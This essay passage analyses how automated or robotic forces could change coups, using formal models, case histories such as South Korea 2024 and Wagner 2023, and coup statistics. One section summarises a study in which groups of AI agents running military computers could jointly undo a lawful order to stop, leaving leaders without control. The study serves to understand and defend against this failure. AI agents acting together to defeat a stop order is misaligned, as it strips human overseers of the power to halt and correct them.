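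If Capozza is right, the success rate of past coups reflects how much risk plotters would accept more than how well states defend themselves, so it is a poor estimate of the chance that an AI-assisted attempt would succeed. A plotter with better tools might try sooner, at the usual odds. But plotters will act near the lowest odds they accept only if their odds improve gradually. If an army receives a thousand obedient robots in one month, its commander's chances could jump from hopeless to excellent without passing through even odds. An automate-first leader might therefore succeed much more often than past plotters did, and the historical success rate would not have predicted it.

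In Capozza's model, how much a participant matters depends on their arms, their command and their proximity to the seat of power. Extra people add nothing by their numbers alone. This changes the worked example again, because it treated its 200 people as interchangeable. A palace guard commander may matter more than a distant division. A president already has command and proximity and lacks only armed people who will obey an illegal order, so a modest number of well-placed machines could substitute for them.

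Sheer numbers may still matter. Orbach thinks that civilian resistance played a large part in defeating the Turkish coup attempt of 2016, when angry crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Perhaps crowds can stop a coup even if they can't carry one out, at least while the tanks have soldiers in them who don't want to run people over.

Capozza argues that because winners purge losers, fear also leads undecided people to pick a side early instead of waiting for others to take the risk. A plotter with a reputation for revenge can benefit from this, but only up to a point, since people don't want to help install a ruler who might purge them too.

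### The guard who can remove the ruler

A ruler who has taken power needs protection from rivals, but a force strong enough to protect him can also remove him. Political scientists call this problem the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, use a simple model to show that the usual conclusion, that a ruler must choose between a dangerous army and a useless one, does not always hold.

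In the model, a ruler picks a general and decides how many troops and weapons he gets. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup against the ruler's own guard. Afterwards, whoever is in charge faces a threat from outside the government, such as an invasion or a rebellion. In each fight, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. A general with forces three times as strong as the ruler's guard beats it with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

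A general who survives the outside threat keeps his present privileges if he stayed loyal, or gains the full value of ruling if he seized power. Suppose, again only for illustration, that ruling is worth 1, his present privileges are worth 0.4, and the trouble of attempting a coup subtracts 0.1. If the outside threat is exactly as strong as the ruler's guard, the general expects 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 from loyalty and 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.46 from a coup, so he rebels. If the threat is twelve times as strong as the guard, he has only a 20% chance of surviving it, and loyalty is worth 0.08 against 0.05 for a coup. He stays loyal because he would probably lose the throne to the outside threat.

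In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat can prevent coups by choosing a general from a privileged group and limiting his resources so that he isn't tempted to seize power. The army may then be too weak to defeat the outside enemy. The ruler also wants the most competent general available, since competence costs nothing and the ruler can always reduce the general's resources.

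The dilemma returns when only the general knows how serious the threat is. If the ruler assumes the threat is small and funds the army accordingly, the army stays loyal but may be too weak to defeat the enemy. If she assumes the threat is large and spends more, a general who knows it is small will use the resources against her.

In this model the general's troops do whatever he decides, and McMahon and Slantchev stress that they aren't trying to explain how anyone organises a coup. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that an army can also be disloyal by staying in barracks while a rebellion or popular uprising removes the ruler. Paine thinks dictators fear competent armies mostly for this reason, since a competent army often survives a change of regime and so has little need to save the old one.

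In *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, Milan Svolik (2012) models what the army demands in return for protecting a dictator. Police and security agencies do most everyday repression, but they can't put down an uprising of tens of thousands of people, so the dictator needs soldiers for that. The weapons and privileges that let soldiers defeat the opposition also let them threaten him. How much they can demand depends on how badly he needs them.

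Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, predicts that military intervention is most likely when the threat from the masses is moderate, and the article's data on many countries support this. A ruler who faces little mass opposition, or accepts the risk of it, can keep the army small and out of politics. A ruler who faces an enormous threat has to give the army whatever it wants. In Cuba in 1936, President Gómez vetoed a bill that would have expanded the army's role in rural schools, so the army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him, and it did. When the threat is moderate, soldiers hint at a coup to win concessions while the government tests whether they mean it, and sometimes one side pushes too far and the military intervenes.

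A leader who seizes power first and plans to replace the soldiers later also can't credibly promise his supporters that he will keep them. Even without robots, dictators who took power in a coup often purge military elites afterwards, and Goldring and Matthews (2024), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, argue that they choose the victims by weighing the advantages and disadvantages. McMahon and Slantchev are sceptical of theories that explain coups by broken promises to the army. They argue that a government can't disband an army overnight, so the army's continuing ability to strike back gives the government a reason to keep paying it. This is a good argument for human armies, but it fails once machines can replace them, because the soldiers would then lose their ability to strike back. In the model of Baker and colleagues, a supporter offered a reward three times as large as his loss from failure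 would help against a regime that takes up to three quarters of the participants to topple. If he thinks he has only a one in three chance of ever enjoying the reward, its expected value merely equals that loss, and the limit falls to one half. But he also has to consider what happens to people who hang back, and as Capozza's fence-sitters show, fear of being purged next week can easily outweigh fear of being replaced by a robot in five years.

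### When the guard is a machine

McMahon and Slantchev assume that every general would like to rule. If patrol robots really obeyed only the ruler, they wouldn't try to take power, so the ruler could make the robot force as strong as the outside threat required without sharing any privileges with it. This would remove the guardianship dilemma, but it would also remove some protection for everybody else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, points out that a government can't do too much harm to the people from whom it recruits its soldiers and police, because those forces might overthrow it or let someone else do so.

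But the people who build, maintain and command the machines might want to rule, or might want something from whoever does. If the general in the earlier example were replaced by a contractor with secret control of an equally strong robot force, the contractor would have the same 75% chance against the ruler's guard, but he wouldn't have to sound out any officers. If that cut the trouble of attempting a coup from 0.1 to 0.02, the outside threat would have to be nearly 50 times as strong as the guard to keep him loyal, compared with 7.5 times for the general.

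Automation also changes what the ruler is uncertain about. She may know how many enemies she has but not whose orders the machines will follow in a crisis. The people who trained and tested the machines will know more about that than she does. A human general's loyalty is also uncertain, but she can watch how he behaves, ask his colleagues about him and appoint his relatives to a neighboring regiment.

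Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, study a related way for a government to lose control while keeping its legal powers. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) increasingly run the computers on which military AI depends. Civilian leaders could order a system to stop and find that the order has no lasting effect and that they have no independent way to enforce it. Sahoo and Shenk analyzed a hypothetical system of five agents by hand. Starting from normal conditions, no single agent could undo a lawful order to stop, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents could, with each agent using only its own permissions. Inspecting the agents one at a time would not have revealed this problem.

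The result is small and concerns an invented system. Sahoo and Shenk ran no code and claim nothing about who would end up in government, and their agents neither learn nor scheme. Their discussion of politics is useful here mainly for its caution. They argue that AI gives a state more capacity but makes its leaders depend on the agents and the companies that provide them. Yet "political power is not stored in a data centre". Officials, commanders, operators and providers still decide whether to cooperate, and a coup still needs armed organisations to comply.

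A ruler who depends on machines might have to bargain with suppliers much as Svolik's dictators bargain with soldiers. If only one company can maintain the machines, it can demand a great deal. Without threatening a coup, it could stop servicing the machines and let the ruler's enemies overthrow the ruler, which is the kind of disloyalty Paine describes. A ruler with several competent suppliers, or with AI that can do the maintenance, has much more bargaining power. But unlike Batista, a supplier without armed force of its own can be arrested.

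Sahoo and Shenk also point out that leaders may discover that they have lost control only when they try to stop something. This could happen to a usurper as easily as to an elected government. A leader who automates first may not learn whether the machines are loyal until the day of the seizure, when the human army is gone and there is no other force to call on. Testing the machines beforehand would mean giving them an illegal order, or a convincing imitation of one, and this might reveal their purpose to others.

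Sahoo and Shenk favour keeping the power to check, revoke and restore control in separate, simple systems that the ordinary agents can't alter. They concede that the same methods could strengthen an incumbent's hold on power. A stop order that no agent or contractor can undo would protect a dictator from the state's own machines as well as it would a lawful government.

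## Case histories of both orders with human forces

Several rulers have replaced one group of armed people with another, and others have tried to rule with the army they already had, though none has yet replaced his enforcers with machines. Their histories show who refused orders, when they refused, and whether it affected the outcome.

In South Korea in 2024 and the Soviet Union in 1991, leaders used the state's existing forces and failed within days. In Germany after 1933 and Iran after 1979, new rulers came to power and then raised a force they trusted more. These are the closest human parallels to the seize-first order. Russia's Wagner group is closer to the automate-first order, because it was already a well-armed private army when it moved against the defence ministry.

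| Case | Who had to act | Who had to stand aside | How long it took | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2024 | Special forces and police at the parliament | Other commanders, the public | Six hours, then failure | Officers with orders to remove lawmakers |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Troops and KGB commandos in Moscow | Other commanders, the leaders of the republics | Three days, then failure | The commandos and their generals |
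| Germany, 1933–34 | The Nazi party's militia, the police | The president and the army | 17 months until the ruler purged the militia | The president and the army |
| Iran, 1979 onwards | Revolutionary militias | The shah's army | Under three months to found a new force, years to build it up | The shah's generals, before they declared themselves neutral |
| Russia, 2023 | Wagner's fighters | Soldiers and police on the road to Moscow | About a day, then a deal | Those soldiers, or Wagner's own men |

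### South Korea, December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol, a former prosecutor, won the presidency in 2022 by less than one percentage point, and his party never controlled the National Assembly. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, reports that he gave key posts in the army, police and intelligence service to alumni of his high school. On the night of 3 December 2024 he declared martial law and banned the activities of the Assembly and the political parties. South Korea's constitution allows martial law in war or a comparable emergency, but the president must lift it if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it. To keep martial law in force, Yoon therefore had to prevent 151 lawmakers from voting to lift it.

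*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025), by the legal scholar Yoomin Won, gives most of the times below. The times of the police call-up and the end of martial law come from duty logs described in The Korea Times' *Police records reveal tense night of martial law deployment* (2024).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law. |
| 22:46 | Colonel Kim Moon-sang refuses to let the special forces' helicopters into Seoul's airspace, the first of three refusals. |
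| 23:00–23:30 | Seoul's police force orders all its officers to report, including those on medical leave. |
| 23:40 | The helicopters reach the Assembly. |
| 01:02 | The Assembly votes to demand an end to martial law, with all 190 lawmakers present in favour. |
| 04:30 | Yoon lifts martial law. |

Yoon had plenty of people. Defence ministry data in Korea JoongAng Daily's *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed* (2024) show about 1,500 troops, of whom 1,139 came from the special forces. Another 49 were counterintelligence agents whose job was to arrest lawmakers and other prominent people. Prosecutors counted 4,749 soldiers and police altogether, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Counterintelligence Group Chat "Arrest Woo Won-sik, Lee Jae-myung, and Han Dong-hoon"*. About half of them went to the Assembly, and a quarter stood guard around Yoon's own office and residence.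 (The counts don't quite agree, since the police logs alone show 3,700 officers.)

Many of these people did what Yoon wanted. According to the Constitutional Court's judgment (in English in The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*), Yoon phoned the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly. Some lawmakers had to climb fences to get in, and others never got in. Soldiers broke windows and entered the main building.

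But nobody dragged the lawmakers out. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, said Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors before enough members arrived for a vote. In OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024), Kwak says he knew the order was illegal and did not relay it. The Korea Times (2024) reports that he halted the troops' entry after field commanders told him, "We cannot proceed."

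It is unclear how far the order was passed on. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, a special forces officer at the scene, testified that he had received an order to drag lawmakers out, which casts doubt on Kwak's claim that he kept it to himself. JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025) reports that Yoon denied giving the order. Another general, Lee Jin-woo, withdrew his testimony that Yoon had given him such an order, according to Lokmat Times' *South Korea* (2025). The Constitutional Court nevertheless found that Yoon had told the special forces to drag lawmakers out.

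Officers lower down mostly refused by stalling. Kim Moon-sang turned the helicopters away because nobody would tell him clearly what they were for, which delayed them by about 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, ordered to bring out the lawmakers, told his men to wait on the far side of a bridge. At one army corps, the legal director, Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, advised that the martial law declaration was unconstitutional, and the corps sent no troops, though Won notes that other corps did.

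Yoon sent a second set of soldiers to the National Election Commission to search its computers. All seven members of the counterintelligence command's legal office objected to seizing the servers. The Korea Times (2024) reports that no servers left the building and that some of the soldiers spent their time eating instant noodles at a nearby shop. The Constitutional Court found that other soldiers controlled access to the commission, took duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system.

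#### How much the stalling mattered

The political commentator Wang (2025), in *Who do the soldiers stand for?*, thinks the field officers' delays decided the outcome and that the plan would probably have worked without them. The margin was fairly small, since the lawmakers would have been one short of a majority if 40 of the 190 had still been outside at 01:02. GIGA gives more credit to the public. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his rush to the Assembly and asked people to come and defend it, and those who came physically blocked the soldiers.

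These explanations fit together well, because the crowd at the doors meant that soldiers could clear the chamber only by hurting people, and the officers on the spot were unwilling to do that. Either the crowd or the officers' unwillingness might not have been enough alone. The Constitutional Court credited both in explaining how the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly.

Some of the restraint may have come from Yoon, though. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) praises a brigade commander for keeping live ammunition away from his troops. But the criminal court that later convicted Yoon counted his own ban on carrying live ammunition as a mitigating factor, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Insurrection Ringleader' Yoon Gets Life in First Trial*. So we can't tell from this case how these soldiers would have responded to an order to shoot.

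The vote could not physically stop anyone, and in 1952 the president ignored a similar resolution (Won 2025, *Testing Democratic Resilience*). The difference in 2024 was how soldiers, police and officials responded. One possible reason the vote worked so fast, based on Singh's theory of coups as coordination games, is that it was public, so each officer knew that all the others had heard that the orders no longer had a legal basis.

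One force did stay loyal to Yoon, though it could only delay his arrest, not govern the country for him. After the Assembly impeached him, hundreds of Presidential Security Service agents guarded his residence and blocked the first attempt to arrest him. Investigators took him into custody on 15 January 2025, about two weeks after a court issued the warrant.

#### Refusals before the night itself

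Prosecutors and judges disagree about how long Yoon prepared. The special counsel, an independent prosecutor, traced the plan to at least October 2023. Newsday (2025) reports the counsel's claim that Yoon and his associates put allies in key military posts, removed a defence minister who opposed the plan, and held dinners to win over commanders. The trial court thought the measures were too crude to have taken a year to prepare. Financial News' *Special Prosecutor on Insurrection* (2026) says the court dated the planning to two days before the declaration.

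Two days now looks too short for Yoon's planning. In *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term* (2026), The Korea Times reports that on 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court ruled in a separate case that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to create conditions for martial law. The special counsel dates those flights to October 2024. If Yoon was looking for a pretext then, he already had at least the outline of a plan, though he may have settled the details in December.

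The special counsel also quotes Yoon telling one of his generals that he had wanted to move the troops before declaring martial law "but everyone opposed it." If this is true, the most effective refusal may have been the objections raised in a meeting, which nobody would have counted as resistance to a coup because the coup had not begun. Troops already in place at 22:27 would not have needed Kim Moon-sang's permission to fly, and the lawmakers would have arrived to find them there.

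#### The verdict and the appeal

On 19 February 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the court did not consider an unlawful declaration of martial law enough for that crime, and held that the decisive act was sending the army to paralyse the Assembly. The former defence minister got 30 years. Cho Ji-ho, the national police chief, got 12. He had sent the police who blocked the gates, although Won credits him with then refusing to arrest lawmakers or track down the people on Yoon's list.

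Prison sentences like that change what an officer can expect next time. The court said that commanders who at least implicitly recognised an insurrection and still carried out core tasks could not use their orders as a defence. An officer who helps a little and then stalls may therefore go to prison, so it is safer to refuse at the start. Michigan Public (2025) reports that a law passed in July 2025 bars soldiers and police from the Assembly's grounds without the speaker's consent, even under martial law. So an officer at the gate no longer has to judge whether the whole operation is legal.

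The insurrection verdict is not final. The special counsel asked for the death penalty again in October 2026 (The Korea Times, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*, 2026). The High Court held its last hearing on 5 November and will rule on 26 January 2027 (Yoon Min-sik, The Korea Herald, *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made*, 2026). Yoon Suk Yeol still says he is innocent. At the 5 November hearing, Cho Ji-ho said he deeply regretted not actively opposing the orders.

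### The Soviet Union, August 1991

The Soviet plotters formally controlled even more force. Their committee included the head of the KGB, the defence minister, the interior minister and the vice president. On 18 August 1991 they cut off Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, at his holiday house in Crimea. The next morning they announced a state of emergency, and they sent tanks and several thousand soldiers into Moscow.

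The committee failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, while he was still at his country house. KGB commandos were nearby but had no order to seize him. He drove to the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank and called the committee's actions a coup. Tens of thousands of people gathered around the building, and a few tank crews went over to his side.

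By the second night, the plotters needed forces to storm the parliament. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's elite commando unit, balked when they saw the crowd, and senior army and interior ministry commanders made excuses not to move. Three young men died that night in a clash with an armoured column some distance from the parliament. The defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow the next morning, and Gorbachev was back in the capital early on 22 August.

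Only a few hundred commandos and perhaps a dozen generals had a decision to make during the three days of the Soviet coup. Because they hesitated, the plotters could not use the millions of other soldiers. Their accounts should be read with some caution, since once the coup had failed, every officer who had dithered had a good reason to remember it as a refusal on principle. The same is true of the Korean generals, who gave their accounts to prosecutors. On the night of a coup, though, it makes little difference to a ruler whether a commando is refusing on principle or waiting to see who wins.

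### Germany, 1933 to 1934

Adolf Hitler had already learned that a private force was not enough to seize power. In November 1923 he attempted a coup in Munich with about 2,000 followers, many of them from the SA, the Nazi party's militia. The Bavarian police fired on their march and broke it up, and Hitler went to prison.

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, when the SA had several hundred thousand men and the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000. The army could probably still have beaten the SA, which was poorly armed. It did not intervene because the appointment was legal and many officers liked what Hitler promised them.

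The SA then supplied most of the active help on the streets. In February, the Prussian government enrolled some 50,000 men, largely from the SA, as auxiliary police, who could now arrest the opponents they had been brawling with. On 23 March, SA men and members of the SS, Hitler's smaller and more disciplined guard, crowded the building where parliament voted on a bill to let Hitler's government make laws by itself. The Communist deputies were in jail, in hiding or abroad, and the bill passed by 444 votes to 94. Unlike the soldiers who surrounded the parliament in Seoul but did not go through with dragging out its members, the militia in Berlin did not hesitate. It didn't have to drag anybody out, because the frightened deputies voted the way Hitler wanted.

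By 1934 the SA had grown to around three million men, and its leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted it to absorb the army. The generals objected. Hitler needed the generals more than he needed the SA, both to fight the war he intended and to take over the presidency from Hindenburg, who was dying. From 30 June to 2 July 1934, the SS and the secret police murdered Röhm, other SA leaders and old enemies, at least 85 people in all. The army lent weapons and transport and kept quiet even though the SS had killed two generals. On 2 August, when Hindenburg died, soldiers began to swear an oath to Hitler personally.

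Hitler had depended on the SA as his main force on the streets for 17 months. Its three million men did not defect when he turned on them, which is a reason not to count on enforcers rebelling as soon as they see their replacement coming. Röhm had sent the SA on leave for July and was staying at a lakeside hotel. He knew he had enemies, but he doesn't seem to have believed that Hitler would have him killed. The rank and file had no warning and no leaders to organise them.

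Hitler depended on the army until his death, despite his almost unlimited power and the fanatical SS, partly because he kept starting wars that only a large army could fight. The SS eventually fielded hundreds of thousands of soldiers, but in 1939 its military units were still tiny beside an army of millions. Army officers still had the means to try to kill him in July 1944, more than eleven years after he became chancellor.

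### Iran after 1979

Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini came to power through a mass revolution, which Powell and Thyne would not call a coup. But he then had the same problem as any ruler who seizes power before building his own force. Most of the weapons belonged to people who had served somebody else.

The shah left Iran in January 1979. On 11 February, after weeks of strikes, huge demonstrations and desertions, the army's senior commanders declared themselves neutral and ordered their troops back to barracks. The monarchy's last government fell the same day. Khomeini needed the generals only to stand aside, and once they had, they could no longer stop him. Revolutionary courts started executing generals within days.

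The new government purged the army but did not trust what was left of it. On 5 May, less than three months after the army's declaration, Khomeini ordered the creation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a separate force loyal to the revolution. The distrust was reasonable, as the government uncovered a coup plot among officers in July 1980 and arrested hundreds of people.

Two months later Iraq invaded, and Iran needed the soldiers it had been purging. The government released pilots from prison to fly the American-made aircraft that the Guards could not. The Guards grew quickly during the war and gained ground, air and naval branches in 1985. Iran still needed the regular army's aircraft, artillery and trained officers, and the war went on until August 1988. Khomeini founded the Guards within three months of taking power but relied on the regular army for more than nine years, and his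 successor kept that army.

A leader who planned to replace soldiers with robots could be delayed for the same reason. Fielding enough robots to guard the capital might take only months, but fielding enough to hold a border might take years, and an enemy might attack in between. Officers who were still needed during that time would have some bargaining power, as the Iranian pilots did. It is less clear whether they would use it against the leader, since the pilots mostly fought for the government that had jailed them.

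The Guards also became a force that politicians had to take into account. During student protests in July 1999, 24 of their commanders warned President Mohammad Khatami, an elected reformer, in a letter that their patience was running out. In solving the problem of an army loyal to the shah, the founders had created another armed body with views about who should govern.

### Wagner's mutiny, June 2023

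Wagner began in 2014 as a private military company financed by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. The Russian government used it in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries for operations it preferred not to admit to. Wagner was a separate force with its own commanders and heavy weapons, though it was not designed to seize power in Russia or to protect Putin from the army. The state paid for it, and Putin said after the mutiny that it had received about 86 billion roubles, around a billion dollars, in the year to May 2023.

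Prigozhin recruited tens of thousands of prisoners for the war in Ukraine and quarrelled more and more openly with the defence ministry. On 10 June 2023, the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. This would have ended Wagner's independence, and Prigozhin refused. On the night of 23 June his men crossed back into Russia. By morning they held the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column was driving towards Moscow. The column shot down several aircraft and came within about 200 kilometres of the capital before Prigozhin accepted a deal brokered by the president of Belarus and turned it back. He died in a plane crash on 23 August.

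Hardly any soldiers joined the Rostov mutiny, and hardly any fought it on the ground. In Seoul, the president's plan failed because he needed soldiers to act and they did as little as possible. The same behaviour helped the mutineers in Rostov, because the Russian president needed people willing to shoot at their column. A passive army therefore does not reliably uphold the law.

Wagner, like the SA, had served a ruler who was about to discard it or reduce its power. Wagner had written notice and a deadline three weeks away, and its leader was with his armed men, so it rebelled. The SA had no such notice, and its leader was on holiday. An army that orders robots to replace its infantry would give its soldiers years of notice, which is closer to Wagner's situation than the SA's, unless the ruler could pass the robots off as help for the soldiers.

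Robots built to obey would not resent a new contract as Prigozhin did, though the contractor who controlled them might.

### Forces that do not deliberate

In Moscow and Seoul, refusal took effect at the last step, when the plan required people to use violence against others in front of them. In Germany and Iran, the people best able to refuse were the president and the generals who let the new ruler take power, and they had mostly lost their chance to stop him before he built a new force. These five cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can't be used to estimate how often either pattern occurs. They also overrepresent visible refusals, because a failed coup leaves trials and witnesses proud of what they did, while a plot abandoned after one minister refuses may leave no record.

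All these forces consisted of people who could think about their orders and about each other, and almost every delay in Seoul depended on that. Cho Sung-hyun had to see that something was wrong with his instructions before he stopped at the bridge, and the soldiers with the noodles had to want to be late. The share of officers who stalled that night cannot be used to estimate how many machines would stall, because machines of the same model with the same instructions would probably all act the same way.

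Kim Moon-sang's refusal is a partial exception. He had authority over the airspace, asked why the helicopters were coming, and refused when he got no clear answer. An automated air traffic system could apply the same rule, perhaps more consistently than a colonel under pressure from a general, provided nobody had given the president a way to override it. The Diplomat says that field commanders that night received orders as vague as "occupy the National Assembly". Officers used their own judgement to interpret these orders, and several used the vagueness as an excuse to do less. A machine's response to the same order would depend on its designers' choices, which we can't predict from these histories.

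## Coup counts and surveys of soldiers

A few famous cases can show how refusal works, but not how often it happens. Political scientists have tried to measure how often by counting coups across the world, and a few have asked soldiers what they would do. No coup in their data involved robots, so the data are more relevant to the seize-first order than to the automate-first order. The nearest thing to evidence on building an automated force comes from rulers who built a second human force.

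### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne originally counted 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They have kept adding to the list since, and *Coups and regimes*, a more recent tabulation of their data, gives 491 attempts and 245 successes (49.9%). When Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, they warned that substantial revisions would follow within weeks. Soldiers there fought forces loyal to the ruling junta for several hours and lost, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

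Since 1950 the average country has had a coup attempt about once every 25 years, but attempts are very unevenly spread. Bolivia has had 23. Haiti and Venezuela have each had 13, of which 9 succeeded in Haiti and none in Venezuela.

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares a new list of coups with several others, including those by Singh, by Monty and Donna Marshall, and by the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois.

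| List | Years | Attempts | Successes | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| Cline Center, military coups | 1946–2005 | 511 | 227 | 44% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |

The top two lists differ more than they appear to. Albrecht and colleagues dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's coups for reasons such as missing evidence or civilian leadership, and added 37 others. They also required the plotters to hold power for ten days rather than seven. "About half" is therefore a fair summary, but the difference between 48% and 51% deserves little weight. The figure also partly reflects how much risk plotters will take, because, as Capozza argues, they tend to wait until their odds look acceptable.

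The bigger problem is that the lists leave out some plots. The Cline Center now counts 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. The success rate is 54% if we ignore the conspiracies and 41% if we count them as failures. Neither number is quite right, since governments invent some conspiracies and never hear of others. But the lower one is more relevant to a leader who automates force in secret, because that leader could fail during preparation.

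Powell and Thyne also exclude self-coups. They removed 52 of them while checking earlier lists, so their success rate doesn't apply to a sitting president who tries to seize more power. The Council on Foreign Relations gives four recent examples, which are far too few to estimate a rate. Tunisia's self-coup in 2021 lasted, while those in Gambia, Peru and Senegal failed or were short-lived.

### Coups from the top, middle and bottom

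In *Seizing Power*, Singh sorted coups by the rank of their leaders. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead coups from the middle, and captains, sergeants and ordinary soldiers lead coups from the bottom. He found that roughly two thirds of coups from the top succeeded, compared with about two fifths from the middle and fewer than a third from the bottom.

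This is the opposite of what we'd expect if coups were mainly battles, since a colonel has troops at hand and a general may have only an office and a telephone. But a general can call the kind of commanders' meeting that Davidson described, while a sergeant has to capture a radio station first.

But rank may matter less than political position. Albrecht and colleagues therefore separated "elite officers", such as defence ministers, service chiefs and junta members, from "combat officers", who have no share in political power. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he helped overthrow Egypt's king in 1952 and when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954. He belonged to the junta by 1954, so only the later coup counts as an elite one. In their data, 49 combat officer coups had a general among the plotters, and 40 elite coups had none. Elite coups were still much more likely to succeed, so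 the advantage of starting at the top doesn't depend on how Singh sorted the cases.

Insiders also lead many coup attempts. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026), which covers 1950 to 2020, found that high-ranking officers were the largest group of leaders and that civilians led few coups.

These results are somewhat encouraging for a leader who seizes power first. A president can summon commanders more easily than a general can, and doesn't need to capture the radio station. But about a third of coups from the top failed, even though the generals who led them had usually spent their careers among the people whose help they needed. A civilian president may know hardly any of the colonels. Yoon, for example, could give orders to the whole South Korean army, but some of his officers waited at a bridge instead of crossing it.

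The results are much worse for a company executive, who is outside the hierarchy altogether.

### What happens when a ruler builds a second force

A leader who automates first has to build a new armed force while the old one can still object. Rulers have often faced a similar problem when creating counterweight forces, such as presidential guards, militias and militarised police that don't answer to the army's commanders.

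De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had such forces. But the forces did not reduce the number of attempts, and creating a new one raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. She compiled her data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news stories (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*).

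A made-up example shows how this risk could add up over a long programme. Suppose a country has the average 4% chance of a coup attempt in any year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attempt is about 34%. If the ruler adds to a new force every year, and each addition doubles the odds of an attempt that year, the yearly chance rises to a little under 8% and the ten-year chance to about 55%. A ruler might accept the extra risk for one year, but automating an army takes much longer than that.

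De Bruin also looked closely at sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, she found that counterweights helped mainly because their members had a reason to fight, since the new rulers might disband them if the coup succeeded. The plotters' difficulty in coordinating with a separate force whose officers they seldom met mattered less.

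The type of force seems to matter too. New militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt the next year, but De Bruin found no statistically significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police. Her case studies fit this only partly. Fidel Castro in Cuba and Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone created paramilitary police and stayed in power. Modibo Keita created a militia in Mali and lost power in a coup, as the statistics would suggest, but Kwame Nkrumah also lost power in a coup after creating a presidential guard in Ghana. De Bruin may also have had too few cases to detect an effect for presidential guards or militarised police.

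A more basic doubt is whether new forces cause coup attempts at all. Rulers probably create guards when they think a coup is coming, and they may often be right. De Bruin concedes that her data can't rule this out. Other researchers disagree with her about attempts. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, wrote that dividing the armed forces makes soldiers less able to attempt a coup. The economist Gutmann, reviewing De Bruin's book, said his own research had left him unimpressed with counterweights as a way to prevent coups. He wanted to see whether her results on coup success held up with other measures of counterweights.

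Timing may explain some of the disagreement. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) asks how dictators divide their forces when the army might retaliate, and builds on earlier findings that they have to choose the right moment. After the failed Turkish coup of 2016, for example, President Erdoğan purged the armed forces when few officers could object. A similar crisis might make it much easier for a leader to get obedient machines.

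#### Would soldiers react the same way to machines?

Soldiers might resent robots more than they resent a presidential guard, because a guard takes some of the army's money and prestige, while robots could take the soldiers' jobs. But De Bruin studied forces outside the army's command, so her finding about new forces may not apply if the army itself buys the robots and its officers command them. Soldiers may then see the robots as better equipment rather than a rival. They would have less reason to act early, even if the command system let a president take control of the machines later.

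In De Bruin's account, guards resist a coup because they fear for their own futures, whereas a robot would resist only if its designers had made it do so. A robot could be more reliable than a guard because it wouldn't want the presidency for itself. Niger's present ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, commanded the presidential guard when he overthrew the president in 2023. But someone with secret control of the robot might want the presidency, as in the earlier example of the contractor.

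De Bruin finds that a coup attempt is more likely to turn into a civil war when the ruler has an armed counterweight. If soldiers move against a half-built robot force because they think they will soon be unable to, they might start a civil war rather than prevent a dictatorship.

### When soldiers desert a government facing crowds

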